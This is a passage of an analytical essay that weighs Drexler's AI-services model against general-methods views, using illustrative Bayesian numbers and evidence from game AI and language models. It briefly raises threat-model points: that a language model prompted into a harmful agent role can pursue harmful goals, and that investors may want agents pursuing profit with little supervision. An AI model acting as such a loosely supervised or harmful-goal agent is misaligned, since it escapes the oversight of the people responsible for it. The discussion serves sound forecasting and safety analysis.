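For this example, the services reading is that AI development will continue to produce bounded products, and the general-methods reading is that broad systems will make separately built products uncompetitive. The probabilities below are illustrative.

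| Observation | Services reading | General-methods reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method covers similar games | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| A new kind of game needs a new project | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

Both readings make both observations likely. Supporters of services expect developers to reuse their tools, and supporters of general methods can accept that the methods of the 2010s were immature. If the two observations are independent on each reading, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.89 × 1.20, or about 1.07. Someone who started at 50% would move to about 52% in favour of the services reading. Other numbers would give a different answer, but the change in belief stays small as long as both readings make the observations likely.

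Counting repeated cases can make weak evidence look strong. Laboratories looked for games that needed new projects, so finding that a new kind of game needed one was nearly certain on either reading. If the probability was 0.99 on the services reading and 0.97 on the other, ten such games would raise belief in the services reading only from 50% to 55%. If each game were instead counted as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.20, the combined ratio would be 1.20¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the belief would rise to 86%.

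A single result that is much more probable on one reading than on the other would change belief more. Suppose one trained system reached expert strength at an unfamiliar kind of game without anyone building anything for that game, and that the probability of this was 0.05 on the services reading and 0.40 on the other. Belief in the services reading would then fall from 50% to 11%.

The same reasoning applies to forecasters. In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one reader warned against judging Drexler by a list of correct predictions, especially easy ones, such as the prediction that AI would still use deep learning in 2023. The fair test is to compare his record with those of other forecasters. Barnett agreed, and added that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score.

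In 2019, readers of Drexler's report tried to find a prediction on which the two sides would disagree. One proposal was that AI services would automate over 75% of a list of difficult jobs, such as lawyer, engineer and chief executive, within 75% of the time it takes to develop a single superhuman AGI. The two sides do disagree about this, but nobody can check the prediction until a superhuman AGI exists.

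### One trained system for many tasks

Large language models are a better test of the AI services model than most game-playing systems, because one trained system performs many different tasks. AlphaZero used a general method to train a separate player for each game, while a language model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a chess position with the same parameters.

After the Olympiad result, Brown wrote that researchers working on Go, Dota, poker and Diplomacy typically spent years on an AI that "masters one narrow domain and does little else", whereas the model that won gold was not specific to the Olympiad. It worked without tools or internet access, under the same time limits as the human contestants.

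The laboratories' goals had also changed. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the Olympiad project, told Scientific American that everything the team did also had to be useful for building AGI and better general models. AlphaGo's developers had needed only a Go player. The two records therefore differ partly because people set out to build different things, although wanting a broad system would not have been enough to produce one.

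Language models count against the services model as many readers understood it in 2019, with separate specialised systems. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that broad language models had a probability of 0.2 under that reading and 0.5 under the general-methods reading. Belief in the services reading would then fall from 50% to 29%. A version that Drexler revised after seeing language models can be correct, but it should not be credited with predicting them.

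### Drexler's 2023 account and the objections to it

In his 2023 update, Drexler wrote that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated", but that his abstract model still fitted AI development quite well. He pointed out that developers still adapt a general model to each role with prompts, extra training or data from the field.

He also thought language models strengthened his distinction between learning and competence. AlphaZero had to play to learn, whereas a language model can acquire broad knowledge from text without acting in any environment. Developers were already using language models to produce training data and feedback for other models, which fitted his prediction that AI would improve AI without any system modifying itself.

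Drexler also conceded that a language model can play the part of an agent with harmful goals if someone prompts it to, and he thought people would probably build general agents even though services had reduced their value.

In the comments on Barnett's post, one reader argued that AI could have developed as a collection of modular services, but had instead produced three large laboratories with three large models. Another replied that Drexler had never predicted how concentrated the industry would be, and had said he could easily imagine the whole system of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. If so, the number of laboratories is poor evidence for or against the services model, and the number of separately trained systems is more relevant.

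A second dispute was about the word "narrow". One reader noted that Drexler's report allowed services to have broad knowledge, and suspected that people were confusing narrow goals with narrow knowledge. Barnett answered that his objection was about the cost of training, not how much a service knows, so both could be right.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* also points out that if most services are built from a few base models, a flaw in one model could spread to every service that uses it. Drexler relies on separate systems to check each other's work, but services adapted from the same language model may make the same mistakes, unlike chess programs with different designs. Developers could reduce the problem by using models from different companies, as long as several competitive ones exist.

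Other critics thought Drexler underestimated the demand for agents. An investor might want a system that can pursue profit in any way it finds, with little supervision. In a military conflict, a single agent might react faster than a group of services that have to coordinate. These would be reasons to build general agents even if services are just as capable. Most game systems don't help in judging these arguments, because the owner of a Go-playing system gains nothing by giving it a wider task.

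### Specialists under a general coordinator

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler returned to the economics of specialisation. The computing needed to train a language model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more training text. The same amount of computing could therefore train one model with 500 billion parameters, 100 with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with five billion each. The 100 models would have five trillion parameters in total, ten times as many as the large one, and each would need much less computing to run.

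This calculation assumes the specialists have little knowledge in common. Suppose 40 billion of each model's 50 billion parameters hold knowledge every specialist needs, such as grammar and everyday facts. The 100 models then hold 40 + 100 × 10 = 1,040 billion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge, only about twice as much as the single model. A model with five billion parameters would be too small to hold even the shared part. Ngo's argument that many services need the same faculties therefore weakens the case for specialists considerably.

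Drexler answers that one large model can specialise in broad understanding and pass well-defined tasks to smaller ones. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model uses 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

He attributes the dominance of large general models to the difficulty of coordinating people. Doctors and materials scientists rarely know how to train a model, and AI companies rarely have their expertise, so it was easier to spend money on a single model that learned everything. He expects AI assistants to remove this barrier by helping experts build their own models. That is plausible, but his evidence that industry was already changing is weak. His main source is an AI-written summary of an AI-written report, which he says he did not verify and asks readers not to cite as fact. In the same essay, he admits that in 2019 he "had no idea"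 how strong and general language models could become.

By the time of the *Framework* essay, Drexler was calling intelligence "a resource, not an entity". He wrote that systems with many components had become dominant, and that so-called agentic software mostly organises bounded tasks. He proposes handling large projects as human institutions do. Some systems would propose plans and others would criticise them, people would choose among the plans, and specialised systems would carry out the parts within fixed budgets. He describes the work as an analysis of options, not a prediction, but he also writes that events have moved in the direction his framework anticipated. Readers can fairly test that second claim as a forecast.

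*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, similarly suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model can. But the agents in such a society need not be specialists. The four Minecraft agents, for example, were copies of one general model. Jang's project, in which a general model helped build a small Go player, was closer to Drexler's picture.

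To test whether Drexler is right about specialisation, researchers could give the same budget and tools to a team of specialised models and a team of identical general models, then compare their results on tasks new to both teams. This would be a better test than counting how many companies use several agents at once, which would not settle the question.
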